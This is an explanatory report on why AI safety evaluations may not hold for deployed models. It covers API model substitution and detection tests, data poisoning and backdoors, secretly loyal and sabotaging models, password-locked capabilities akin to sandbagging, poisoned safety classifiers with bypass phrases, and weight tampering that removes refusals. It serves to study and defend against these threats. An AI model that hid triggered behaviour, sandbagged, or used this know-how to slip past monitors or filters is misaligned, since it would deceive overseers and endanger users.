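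The most obvious motive for substituting a model is money. A provider might charge for Llama 3.1 405B and serve the 70B version, which needs far less hardware. A provider might also reroute requests when the promised model is overloaded, or substitute by mistake. Zhu and colleagues cite a bug report according to which LM Studio, a program for running models, ignored the requested model name whenever only one model was running. A malicious provider might serve a model with harmful extra training, or add instructions that switch off the model's safeguards.

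How many answers a provider has to replace depends on the motive. Swapping one answer in 1,000 saves at most 0.1% of the serving bill, so substitution to save money is only worthwhile on a large scale. Someone who wants to plant a flaw in one company's code may need to replace only one answer.

### Evidence from unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it. The researchers found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers. They then tested eight models at each of three services with a fingerprinting tool, which sends set questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was not the promised model.

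Some of those 11 mismatches are probably the tool's errors. In two of them, the closest match was a larger sibling of the promised model, such as GPT-5 for GPT-5-mini, which a provider has little reason to serve at the smaller model's price. Two services that sold GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition, which a model of that size is unlikely to do. Zhang and colleagues say that a match is evidence of a model's identity but doesn't prove it.

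When the researchers disguised harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash by reversing the letters, the official service scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the three resellers scored about 0.67. A safety researcher who used a reseller would have concluded that Gemini was safer than it is. Checking the model's identity would not have prevented the mistake, because the fingerprints of all three resellers matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy on medical exam questions also fell from 84% to about 37% through the resellers. The cause of these differences is less certain, but the researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off.

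### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detection as a two-sample test. The tester collects one sample of answers from the service and another from a reference, such as open weights downloaded from the developer. The tester then checks whether the samples differ enough to reject the null hypothesis that both come from the same distribution.

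In their main set-up, the tester asks both the service and the reference to continue each of 25 snippets of Wikipedia text ten times. The tester then measures agreement between pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where their tokens match. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the average agreement within the reference sample, plus the average agreement within the service's sample, minus twice the average agreement between the two.

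Suppose answers from the same source agree at 6 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different sources agree at only 4. The statistic is 6 + 6 − 2 × 4 = 4, whereas two samples from one model would give a value near zero. To check whether chance could explain a value of 4, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the statistic each time. If 4 is higher than 95% of the shuffled values, the tester rejects the null hypothesis that both samples came from the same distribution.

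With these 250 requests to the service, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It also detected nearly every swap between different models, though only about three-quarters of those within the Llama family.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial versions of four Llama models, offered by nine companies, for less than $1 per audit. They flagged 11 of the 31 as different from the reference, even after allowing for either of two number formats in the reference. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. This doesn't show that Perplexity served another model, because its answers were less varied than the reference's, which a different text-generation setting could cause.

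### One answer per prompt

A provider could notice a customer sending the same odd request ten times and answer it with the genuine model. To avoid this, the rank-based uniformity test from Zhu and colleagues sends each prompt to the service only once and takes its prompts from real conversations, so they look like ordinary traffic. The null hypothesis is that, at the same settings, the service has the same output probabilities for every prompt as the reference, which is again a copy of the weights that the tester runs locally.

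The tester sends 100 prompts to the service and generates 100 answers to each with a local copy of the reference model. The tester scores every answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens each of its tokens appears. For each prompt, the tester then ranks the service's answer by score among the 100 local ones. If the service uses the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the 100 ranks should be spread evenly. Ranks that bunch together are evidence of a different model.

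Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replaced answers from none to all and averaged their test's power over that range, so a score near 1 means the test detects even low rates of substitution. Their test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 against 4-bit copies of three small models, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for Gao and colleagues' method. It scored between 0.86 and 0.90 against hidden instructions that switch off safeguards. Neither method could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. This may matter little for refusal rates, which barely changed in the 8-bit copies that Kaya examined.

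In one of their trials on live services, a harmless difference caused false alarms. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each Mistral answer, which shifted every later character by one position. The two-sample test flagged the service every time. Once the researchers restored the space, the test flagged it in only 21% of trials.

### Allowing for honest differences

*CertClaim* (2026) criticises both tests for comparing a service with the promised model in only one configuration, so that an honest provider who changes a setting appears to be cheating. This criticism is slightly unfair to Gao and colleagues, who allowed for two number formats, but providers also vary the temperature, penalise repetition and add default system prompts, often without saying so.

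*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests for substitution using the composite null hypothesis that the promised model would produce the observed answers in at least one acceptable configuration. Its four-step method relies on the fact that an honest change of settings shifts all the answers somewhat, while partial substitution adds individual answers that the promised model would be very unlikely to produce.

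1. The tester runs each answer through a local copy of the promised model and measures how surprising it is. For each token, the surprise *s* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The tester subtracts the surprise *H* that the model would expect on average, adds up the differences, and divides by their standard deviation: *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²), where *σ*² is the variance of *s*.
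2. Because a higher temperature makes every answer more surprising, the tester finds the one temperature that brings the average *z* of the whole batch closest to zero.
3. The tester counts the answers that still have a *z* above 3.
4. The tester compares this count with a limit taken from simulated honest audits in 16 to 19 configurations. The limit is the highest count that any configuration needs to keep its false alarms to 5%. In the experiments it was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

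Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 honest endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's offering of one model) that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4 31B. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every endpoint. They collected 143,955 responses in total, including those from the substitute models. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

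When 10% of the answers came from another model, a 200-request audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. With the same allowance for honest variation, the two earlier tests detected none of the 10% substitutions in the settings where Mei and colleagues compared the methods. Mei and colleagues adapted the earlier tests themselves and gave the two-sample test two answers per prompt instead of ten, but it also detected nothing in a separate run with ten.

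The hardest substitute to catch was Qwen3.6-27B, the promised model's predecessor. When the researchers took its long answers from the developer's own platform, the audit detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it wrote a quarter of the answers. The 26 endpoints also may not all have served the promised model. The researchers classified them from the providers' documentation and a short check of their settings. If any secretly served something else, the apparent absence of false alarms is partly due to substitutions the audit missed.

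Accepting more configurations prevents false accusations of substitution but makes a pass less informative about safety. The accepted configurations include 4-bit weights, and some 4-bit copies lose most of their refusals. A service could therefore pass the audit honestly and still refuse far fewer harmful requests than the tested model did.

### Checking a reseller against the official service

To check a service against the promised model, all three of these tests need that model's weights, which only the developer has for a closed model such as Claude. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test for relays, services that pass requests on to other companies' models. The test mostly uses the developer's official service as the reference. Its null hypothesis is that the relay and the official service have the same distribution of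 answers to the test questions.

The five questions each ask the model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the distribution of choices serves as a fingerprint. The tester asks the relay each question 50 times, 250 requests in all, and compares the counts with 5,000 stored answers from the official service. A chi-squared test measures the difference on each question, and the tester then combines the five results so that a large difference on one question can decide the outcome.

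The researchers tried 16 models in all 240 combinations of promised and substituted model. For the four models whose success rates they plot in detail, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. Auditing one of these four cost $0.003 to $0.048, after a one-off cost of $0.06 to $0.96 for the official answers.

These figures are for full substitution with unchanged settings. When the researchers kept DeepSeek Flash but added an instruction, such as one to answer in lower case, the test rejected the genuine model at least 99% of the time. A relay could also recognise the five questions and send only those to the promised model, a problem that Miao and colleagues leave for future work. *AgentProv* (2026) looks at a model's choices between equivalent software tools instead of its text, and detected all 630 substitutions tried. But *CertClaim* points out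 that a new system prompt may change those choices too.

### Rare and targeted substitution

Suppose a provider sends one request in 1,000 to another model, chosen at random, and a tester sends 200 requests. The chance that the promised model answers all of them is 0.999^200, or about 82%. If it does, no statistical method can detect the substitution from those answers. To have a 95% chance of receiving at least one substituted answer, the tester would need to send about 3,000 requests.

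Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the tester can recognise a single substituted answer. Mei and colleagues' method raises an alarm only if at least six answers in 200 are unusual, and at this rate the expected number of substituted answers is 0.2. At a rate of 10%, the expected number is 20, and the chance of receiving none is less than one in a billion. Output tests are therefore much better at detecting a provider who is cutting costs than one who tampers with a few answers.

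Sending more requests helps only if each one has some chance of reaching the other model. Suppose the provider of Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier, serves altered weights only to accounts that belong to one defence contractor. The tester's sample is random, but it can't include the contractor's requests, so *q* is zero on every prompt. The chance of missing the substitution is therefore 100%, whether the tester sends 200 requests or a million.

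If the contractor runs the test from its own account, its requests can reach the altered model. This works best with a method that uses ordinary prompts, since the provider may use the genuine weights to answer anything that looks like a test. But if the provider alters only answers about one program, the contractor has to include enough requests about that program for the altered answers to stand out. The contractor also has to suspect that it might be a target.

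### The need for a trusted copy

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open model's published weights and compare the outputs with a provider's. For a closed model, outsiders can compare a reseller's outputs with those of the official service, but that doesn't help if they doubt the official provider. If OpenAI served something other than the snapshot it tested, the reference outputs would come from the wrong model too.

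Safety testers could partly get round this by keeping the answers they collect during an evaluation. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service with its own earlier output, which would show whether the service had changed since the test. The comparison would also flag ordinary updates and miss a substitution already in place when the testers collected their answers.

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method reliably detects substitution by a determined provider across all services. Their experiments support this for text-only tests. Classifiers they trained to tell full-precision models from compressed ones were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name revealed at best its family and developer, and even this usually failed when a hidden instruction told the model to claim to be LLaMA. When one answer in five came from an 8-bit copy of a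 large Llama model, the two-sample test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

Cai and colleagues found a stronger signal in log probabilities, which some services return to show the probability the model assigned to each token. Even compressing the model changes these numbers, but the tester still needs a reference copy, and a provider can withhold the numbers or return genuine ones only when it suspects an audit. The researchers consider hardware attestation the most robust alternative, though it requires the provider's cooperation.

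Mei and colleagues have since shown that text alone can reveal 10% substitution at low cost, so the conclusion now looks somewhat too pessimistic about cost-cutting providers of open models. It still holds for closed models and for providers who choose their targets.

### What happens to the safety results

Full substitution has the same effect as replacing Larch's file on the serving machines. Claims about the tested snapshot still hold, but every claim about the deployed model loses its support.

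Partial substitution has less effect on averages. If a share *q* of harmful requests goes to another model, the service's overall refusal rate differs from the tested rate by at most *q*. Suppose Larch refused 96% of harmful requests in testing. If 10% of such requests now go to a model that never refuses, the overall rate is 0.9 × 96%, or 86.4%. If only one in 1,000 goes to that model, the rate is 95.9%. So if an audit that would almost certainly have caught 10% substitution finds none, it gives some assurance about the average refusal rate, at least for the kinds of substitute it can detect.

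It gives much less assurance about findings that a model never does something. "Larch never inserts security flaws" becomes false as soon as one substituted answer contains a flaw. An average can also hide what happens to a particular customer. If the contractor sends one in 1,000 of the harmful requests, and all of its requests go to a model that never refuses, the overall refusal rate is still 95.9%, while the contractor's is zero.

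Substitution can also happen during the test itself, as it may have in some of the papers that relied on unofficial resellers. These papers report how a named model behaved, but may have measured a different one. In that case, even a paper's claim about the snapshot it names fails, because the answers came from a different one.

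## Poisoned training data and behavioural tests

In data poisoning, an attacker places material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The output tests for substitution do not detect this, because they compare a service with a trusted copy of the promised model, and that copy has the same hidden behaviour. The deployed model can be exactly the one that evaluators tested, so the identity assumption can hold even though the origin assumption fails.

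### How poisoned examples end up in the weights

A training program adjusts the weights in response to every example, whoever supplied it. In the earlier example of Larch and the contractor, the attacker planted files that mention the contractor and contain a security flaw. Each time the program processes one of these files, it makes flawed code slightly more probable after the contractor's name. Ordinary examples of secure code do little to undo this, because they don't mention the contractor. The model that best fits both sets of examples writes secure code in general and insecure code when the contractor is mentioned.

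A hash check cannot detect a backdoor introduced by poisoned training data, because the backdoor is already in the file when the developer computes its hash, or fingerprint, at the end of training. The evaluators test a file with that hash and the servers load a file with the same hash, so every comparison succeeds. A match shows only that the file has not changed since the developer computed the hash.

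### How much poison an attack needs

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that data would have to plant 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of a few pages each.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the success of poisoning depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. These were meant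 to create a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. The pattern also appeared when the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on.

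In a further experiment, closer to what safety testers measure, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor. The poisoned models still refused harmful requests that came without the trigger or with a phrase that resembled it. Their scores on standard capability benchmarks were close to those of models fine-tuned on clean data, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

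Anthropic describes the backdoors in these results as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behaviour, so the results don't show that 250 documents could make a leading model do whatever an attacker wants. More complicated behaviour can need far more data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained the same 7-billion-weight model in two ways. With fewer than 1,000 examples, it learned to produce one fixed sentence after one fixed phrase. Training it to favour a particular politician in varied conversations took about 60,000 examples, and it still did so in only about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger the behaviour.

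### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A backdoor planted in web text has to survive everything the developer does to the model afterwards. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and that the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic safety training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

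The best-known evidence that backdoors can persist through safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, the paper also showed that adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave, can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. For an evaluator, this is worse than if the training had no effect, because the visible failures disappear and the test score improves while the model still responds to the real trigger.

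Souly and colleagues note that the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors survived more often in larger models, but that Hubinger and colleagues had not inserted them during pre-training. The two papers therefore cover different stages between a poisoned web page and a released model. The "!Pliny" backdoor in Grok 4 suggests that public text can create a backdoor in a released model, but it was apparently an accident, so it reveals little about how reliably an attacker could create one deliberately.

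### Poisoned data that passes screening

Developers can screen training data before using it, and screening works well against crude poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran two common filters on a published backdoor dataset whose poisoned examples all contained an odd trigger word. The filter that looked for unusual word frequencies and the one that used a language model as a judge both removed every poisoned example.

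The researchers then tested poisoned data without such obvious signs. They instructed one language model to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while writing brief answers to everyday questions. Filters removed every answer that mentioned the target or showed detectable liking for it. The remaining answers looked like material for teaching a model to be concise, but other models trained on them began to name the target as their favourite.

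None of 11 data-level defences reliably stopped this attack. After training on the Reagan data with a random tenth removed, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of answers to questions about its favourites. The figure was 64% when a judge that knew both the method and the target had filtered the data, and 60% when another model had reworded every answer. The informed judge caught only 2.3% of the poisoned Reagan examples, and none of the main filters caught more than 6% for any target. Even a classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped the attack for only one of four targets in a test on a smaller model.

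The attack is less useful to an outsider because its strength depended on the poisoned share of the dataset: 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. In the main experiments, every example was poisoned. Someone who can post a few hundred web pages doesn't control that large a share, though a company that supplies fine-tuning data might. The planted trait was also only a preference, and the researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern that the filters missed.

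Screening can also miss data that causes more serious behaviour. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude produce fine-tuning examples meant to make a small experimental model misaligned, meaning it would act against its developers' intentions in many situations. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

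The researchers call this a deliberately one-sided game. Claude could practise against the monitor, which an outsider normally couldn't do, and the monitor is one of several defences at Anthropic. The result is more relevant to insiders, and to AI systems that already help prepare training data, than to outsiders. It also supports the suggestion in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* that companies could restrict information about how their data filters work, so that an attacker can't keep adjusting poisoned data until it passes.

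#### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a suspicious dataset can appear safe when a developer tests it by training a small model on that dataset alone. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers that another copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers mixed the same lists with 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it mentioned someone else.

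Longer training doesn't explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. In it, *a* is the part of the trait that training attributes to the task (continuing a list of numbers), and *b* is the part it attributes to the trigger (the name Michael). Every poisoned example contains both, so the data fix only the sum, *a* + *b* = 1. The usual penalty on large weights then favours attributing most of the trait to the task. If a tester later asks Michael's model for a short story, the task is absent and only *b* matters, so the model shows little of the trait. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which pushes *a* towards 0 and *b* towards 1, so the name alone becomes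 enough to produce the trait.

The effect extends to harmful behaviour but is smaller there. The researchers trained the model on examples of cheating at a scoring rule, under an instruction that openly asked it to care only about passing the rule. After this training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about the same as before. When only a fifth of the examples were poisoned, the rate under the instruction rose to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal assistant prompt did not change. An evaluator who used only the normal prompt would have concluded that training had not made the model worse, which was true for that prompt but not under the instruction.

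Clean data had little effect on Souly and colleagues' simple backdoors, weakened the preferences in *Phantom Transfer*, and strengthened the conditional behaviour that Clarke and colleagues studied. Nobody has a general rule for how much poisoned data is dangerous. A dataset that passes inspection by itself may have a different effect in the full training mix, so the finished model needs testing too.

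### Poisoned safety classifiers

The same problem affects the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests to a model. These are usually language models with their own fine-tuning data. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which an insider adds wrongly labelled examples to that data so that the classifier lets harmful requests through whenever a secret phrase is present.

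The researchers trained classifiers for biological misuse on about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. At all three sizes, about 32 poisoned examples were enough for the phrase to get harmful requests past the classifier almost every time. In a similar experiment with the data for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, the classifier trained with 32 poisoned examples let through 67 of 100 harmful test requests that contained the phrase, and the one trained with 128 let through all 100. The researchers ran the internal experiment only once with each number of poisoned examples, so the exact figures are uncertain.

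Poisoning sometimes made the classifier easier to fool in other ways, which could have exposed the insider. But in several set-ups robustness fell only slightly, and the researchers judged that a company would probably have deployed the classifier. They measured robustness with fixed collections of attacks. Human red-teamers, who adapt their attacks to the weaknesses they find, might have noticed more.

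A poisoned classifier in front of Larch would make tests of the hosted service misleading even if Larch's own weights were clean. If evaluators also used that classifier to grade Larch's answers, the tools assumption would fail too, and harmful answers containing the phrase would be counted as harmless.

### What a clean test result proves

If Larch passes 10,000 random prompts without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.03%, by the calculation given earlier. This bound holds even if Larch has a backdoor, but the failure rate on ordinary prompts is then a poor guide to what an attacker can do.

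If the trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including it (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000). Evaluators would need about 3 billion tests for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Ordinary users are almost as unlikely to encounter it, so their experience matches the test results. The attacker can put the trigger in every prompt and may get the hidden behaviour every time.

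Such a test should barely change anyone's estimate of the probability that the backdoor exists. Suppose the evaluators initially put it at 1%. A million clean results are certain if there is no backdoor and 99.9% likely if there is one, so by Bayes' rule the probability falls to 0.999%.

Guessing an arbitrary trigger is also unlikely to work. There are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possible strings of ten letters, and trying them all at a million a day would take nearly 400,000 years. Close guesses may not help either, since phrases resembling the trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoor in the models that Souly and colleagues tested.

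Behavioural tests are much more likely to find a trigger that evaluators could put on a list. Larch's trigger is a contractor's name, so evaluators who suspected this kind of attack could request code for each of several thousand defence companies and compare how often it contained flaws. The name might be as rare in ordinary traffic as a random string, but it is far easier to include in a deliberate search.

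### What survives in each kind of test

A poisoned model's measured refusal rate still applies to people who don't know the trigger. If Larch refused 960 of 1,000 harmful requests, it will still refuse about 96% of such requests from most users. But the claim that criminals can get little help from Larch is false for anyone who knows the trigger and everyone they tell. The difference can be large, as with the poisoned Llama models, which refused harmful requests in normal use but complied when the trigger was present.

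Each successful attack a red team finds shows that a vulnerability exists, and the developer should fix it whether or not anyone poisoned the data. The effort the team needed, or its failure to find an attack, is evidence only about attackers who start with the same knowledge. Someone who planted a backdoor in a classifier can bypass the classifier in seconds, even if a skilled red team failed for months.

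Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when it has an opportunity to lie, cheat or sabotage its work. Any misconduct they record is real, whether poisoned data or an ordinary training fault caused it. A low rate of misconduct is reliable only for situations like those tested. Clarke and colleagues' model would have looked normal in a propensity test with an ordinary assistant prompt and worse in one that included the special instruction.

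In an automated audit, an auditing model questions the tested model over several turns, adapts to the answers, and passes the transcript to a judge. These audits can catch bad behaviour that nobody has tried to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with Anthropic's auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, so the result is good evidence that such audits can catch open sabotage but weak evidence that they can catch anything subtler.

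In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger tested models with a secret loyalty to one politician. Their models encouraged users who already held extreme views to take harmful actions that would benefit that politician. Five auditing techniques that used only inputs and outputs never exposed the loyalty until the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best success rate was 17%. A clean result from this kind of audit therefore can't support a claim that a model has no secret loyalty.

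When training data may have been poisoned, a low capability score is much less reliable than a high one. If Larch wrote 12 working exploits, it has that ability even if its training data was poisoned. But an attacker could train a model to perform badly at a dangerous task unless it is given a password. Suppose the developer's rules forbid releasing any model that can write exploits, and an insider wants Larch released anyway. If the insider locks the ability behind a password, Larch fails the exploit tests and the company releases it. Anyone with the password then has a capable hacking tool, even though the official results indicate that Larch is harmless.

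This resembles sandbagging, except that an attacker outside the test has chosen the condition that restores the ability. Evaluators can make the ability harder to hide by training Larch further on the task before they score it. If its score rises sharply after a few examples, that would suggest the ability was already there. A score that doesn't rise would not prove the ability is absent, since the attacker may have prepared for this check too.

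### Advantages on the defenders' side

An attacker has to commit to the poison first, and Souly and colleagues point out that the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Unlike an attacker on the web, developers also choose which sources to use and can watch the whole training run. Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty, which escaped the audits, was much easier to see in the training data. They gave a language model 100 random conversations from each training mix and asked it to rate how concerning each one was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations that got the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three that got the highest rating was.

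One flagged conversation could be enough to start an investigation, but a small random sample is likely to catch poison only if it is fairly common. In Souly and colleagues' largest training sets, 250 poisoned documents would have been among about 155 million, if the other documents had the same average length. A reviewer who read 100,000 at random would have about a 15% chance of seeing one. Developers would have to screen the whole collection automatically, and *Phantom Transfer* shows that some poison passes even automatic screening. Records of where the data came from could narrow the search, and tests that look inside the model may find what conversations with it don't reveal.

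Evaluators are more likely to detect a broad bias. When Draganov and colleagues planted an unconditional liking for Reagan and asked the model simple questions about its favourite things, a judge reported something unusual in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations for a clean model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a released frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, a behaviour people noticed without access to its weights. But the same direct questions worked much less well when Draganov and colleagues made the preference for Reagan depend on a trigger.

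Many planted behaviours also leak beyond their intended trigger. Lamerton and Roger's simple backdoor activated on the wrong inputs up to 21% of the time during training. One of their secretly loyal models, trained with less care, favoured the wrong politician in 19 of 100 conversations, though they think the true figure was nearer 13. Clarke and colleagues found that an instruction similar to the trigger brought out part of the misaligned behaviour. Evaluators can detect such leaks, but they are more likely to catch careless attackers than careful ones, because leaks tend to shrink as the training improves. The simple backdoor's misfires fell to 1%, and the best secretly loyal models almost never favoured the wrong politician.

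In a May 2026 essay on secretly loyal AIs, Banerjee argues that defenders have structural advantages they would lack against a model whose bad aims emerged by accident. Every secret loyalty has a beneficiary, and there are few plausible candidates. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority ones, mainly senior officials and AI executives, or up to about 2,000 if every technical insider is included. Investigators who trace a loyalty to the person who planted it can also remove that person and retrain with more confidence, though Banerjee grants that this works less well against a state.

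He also expects attackers to use AI research agents to do the difficult training work. The attackers would have to give those agents readable instructions, which a company could monitor. He suggests that defenders could rehearse the attack to learn what traces it leaves, but he calls this a weak claim.

The short list of beneficiaries helps, but Lamerton and Roger's auditors succeeded at most 17% of the time when they knew the beneficiary. They did better when they also knew what triggered the loyalty. Checking 25 people against 40 conditions, with 20 audits for each pair, would take 20,000 audits. A large developer could probably run that many, but Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical for even a moderately broad set of possibilities, and no list of conditions would include an arbitrary password. The short list doesn't help with a basic backdoor that serves no identifiable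 person, such as one that makes a model produce gibberish.

Banerjee also argues that customers can compare models from several companies, because one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. This argument is strong when the attacker is an insider, who can usually reach only one company's training data. It is weaker when the attacker poisons web pages, because competing developers collect much of the same public text, although the backdoor may not survive every developer's filters and later training.

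The developer has most of these advantages. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a finished model can't inspect its training data or read employees' instructions to research agents. The developer may also not be a neutral defender, because the leaders of AI companies are among the possible attackers Banerjee worries about most.

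## Changes made directly to the weights

Weight tampering means changing a model's weights without authorisation, either directly or by further training. An attacker who can do this can bypass the developer's data filters and later training, which poisoned training data would have to survive. The attacker may be an engineer with access to the finished weights, an intruder with that engineer's password, or a stranger who uploads an altered copy of a popular open model.

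### Forms of weight tampering

- Further training: the attacker trains the finished model on new examples, which usually changes a large share of the weights by small amounts.
- Editing a few parameters: the attacker changes selected numbers and leaves the rest exactly as they were.
- Altering an adapter: the attacker changes or replaces an adapter that runs alongside the main model. The main file stays identical, so a check of that file alone finds nothing.
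- Corrupting stored or loaded weights: the attacker alters the numbers in a storage system, while someone packages them for release, or in the memory of a running server. If only the copy in memory changes, the file on disk still matches its hash.

RAND thinks such attacks have become easier as public collections of open models have grown, because users often can't verify which model a file was derived from. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that an inspector can examine and remove a separate adapter. An edit to the main weights leaves no separate part to remove.

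### Tampering and permitted modification

Whether a change to a model's weights counts as tampering depends on whether it was authorised. An engineer who secretly retrains the finished snapshot of Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier, has tampered with it. But if Larch's developer publishes the weights under a licence that allows changes, anyone may retrain their own copy without tampering with the original.

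*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Developers can't recall a model after releasing it. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from one site when Casper and colleagues wrote.

Many of the copies of an open model that people use differ from the version that was tested, and the developer knows in advance that this will happen. A published refusal rate still describes the original file, but a developer who wants to know what criminals could do with the model has to test altered copies too. Even when modification is permitted, it can put later users at risk. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution, and any one contributor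 can add a backdoor.

### Safeguards change more easily than abilities

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that further training on as few as ten examples could remove GPT-3.5's safeguards. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic recent measurements in *TamperBench*. They tried nine kinds of tampering, eight of which change the weights, on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights. For each pair of model and attack, they searched 40 configurations for the one that damaged the safeguards most.

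They measured the damage with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. They also rejected any configuration that cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. Even with that limit, the most damaging attack on each model produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74.

A routine benchmark check could easily miss a change of this kind. A model that scored 45% on MMLU-Pro could fall to 40.5% and stay within the limit. Hossain and colleagues used 560 of the benchmark's questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points from sampling alone. A company that reran only this test on a tampered model might attribute the drop to chance.

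In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) offer a reason for the difference. Pre-training has already given the model most of its harmful knowledge, so an attacker often only has to remove the refusals. If someone tampered with Larch this way, it might still write working exploits in about 12 of 40 trials, but its refusal rate could fall from 96% to nearly zero.

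Safeguards can also weaken by accident. *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, including school-level and competition mathematics, made every model tested more likely to give harmful answers, and that the effect grew as training continued. Mixing safety examples into the training data greatly reduced the effect. Even when a company is authorised to adapt a model for its own business, it can't assume that the original refusal rate still applies.

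How much harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards depends on how the developer added them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned several models on 400 harmless conversations and then gave them 40 harmful requests. One model, which had recently been safety-trained with an experimental method, rose from a StrongREJECT score of 0.09 to 0.83. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has Meta's safety training, stayed at 0.12.

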